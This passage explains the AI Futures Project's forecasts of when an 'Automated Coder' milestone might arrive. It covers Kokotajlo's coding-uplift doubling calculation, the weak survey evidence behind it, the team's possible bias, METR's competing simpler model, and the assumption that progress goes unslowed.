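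That update added a simple method based on coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers at leading companies twice as fast at coding, and that they would be about 20 times as fast at the milestone. Since an uplift of 1x means no help, he tracks the amount above 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, and at his estimate of five months each, the milestone would arrive after 21 months, in the first half of 2028.

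The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x from one model and 4x from another seven months later, but the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than these answers imply, partly in deference to colleagues. With a doubling time of eight months, the wait would be almost three years.

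The project also made forecasts from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the values for all three, and the team admits that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another team member, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

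Other models give different dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model of the time. It also criticises that model's sensitivity to whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, an assumption that could by itself move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since reduced this sensitivity by relying more on coding uplift.

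The project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's calculation from uplift suggests. All the forecasts in the project's latest update assume that governments don't slow progress and that it goes as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 already break that second assumption, so the real dates may be later even if the technical estimates are right.
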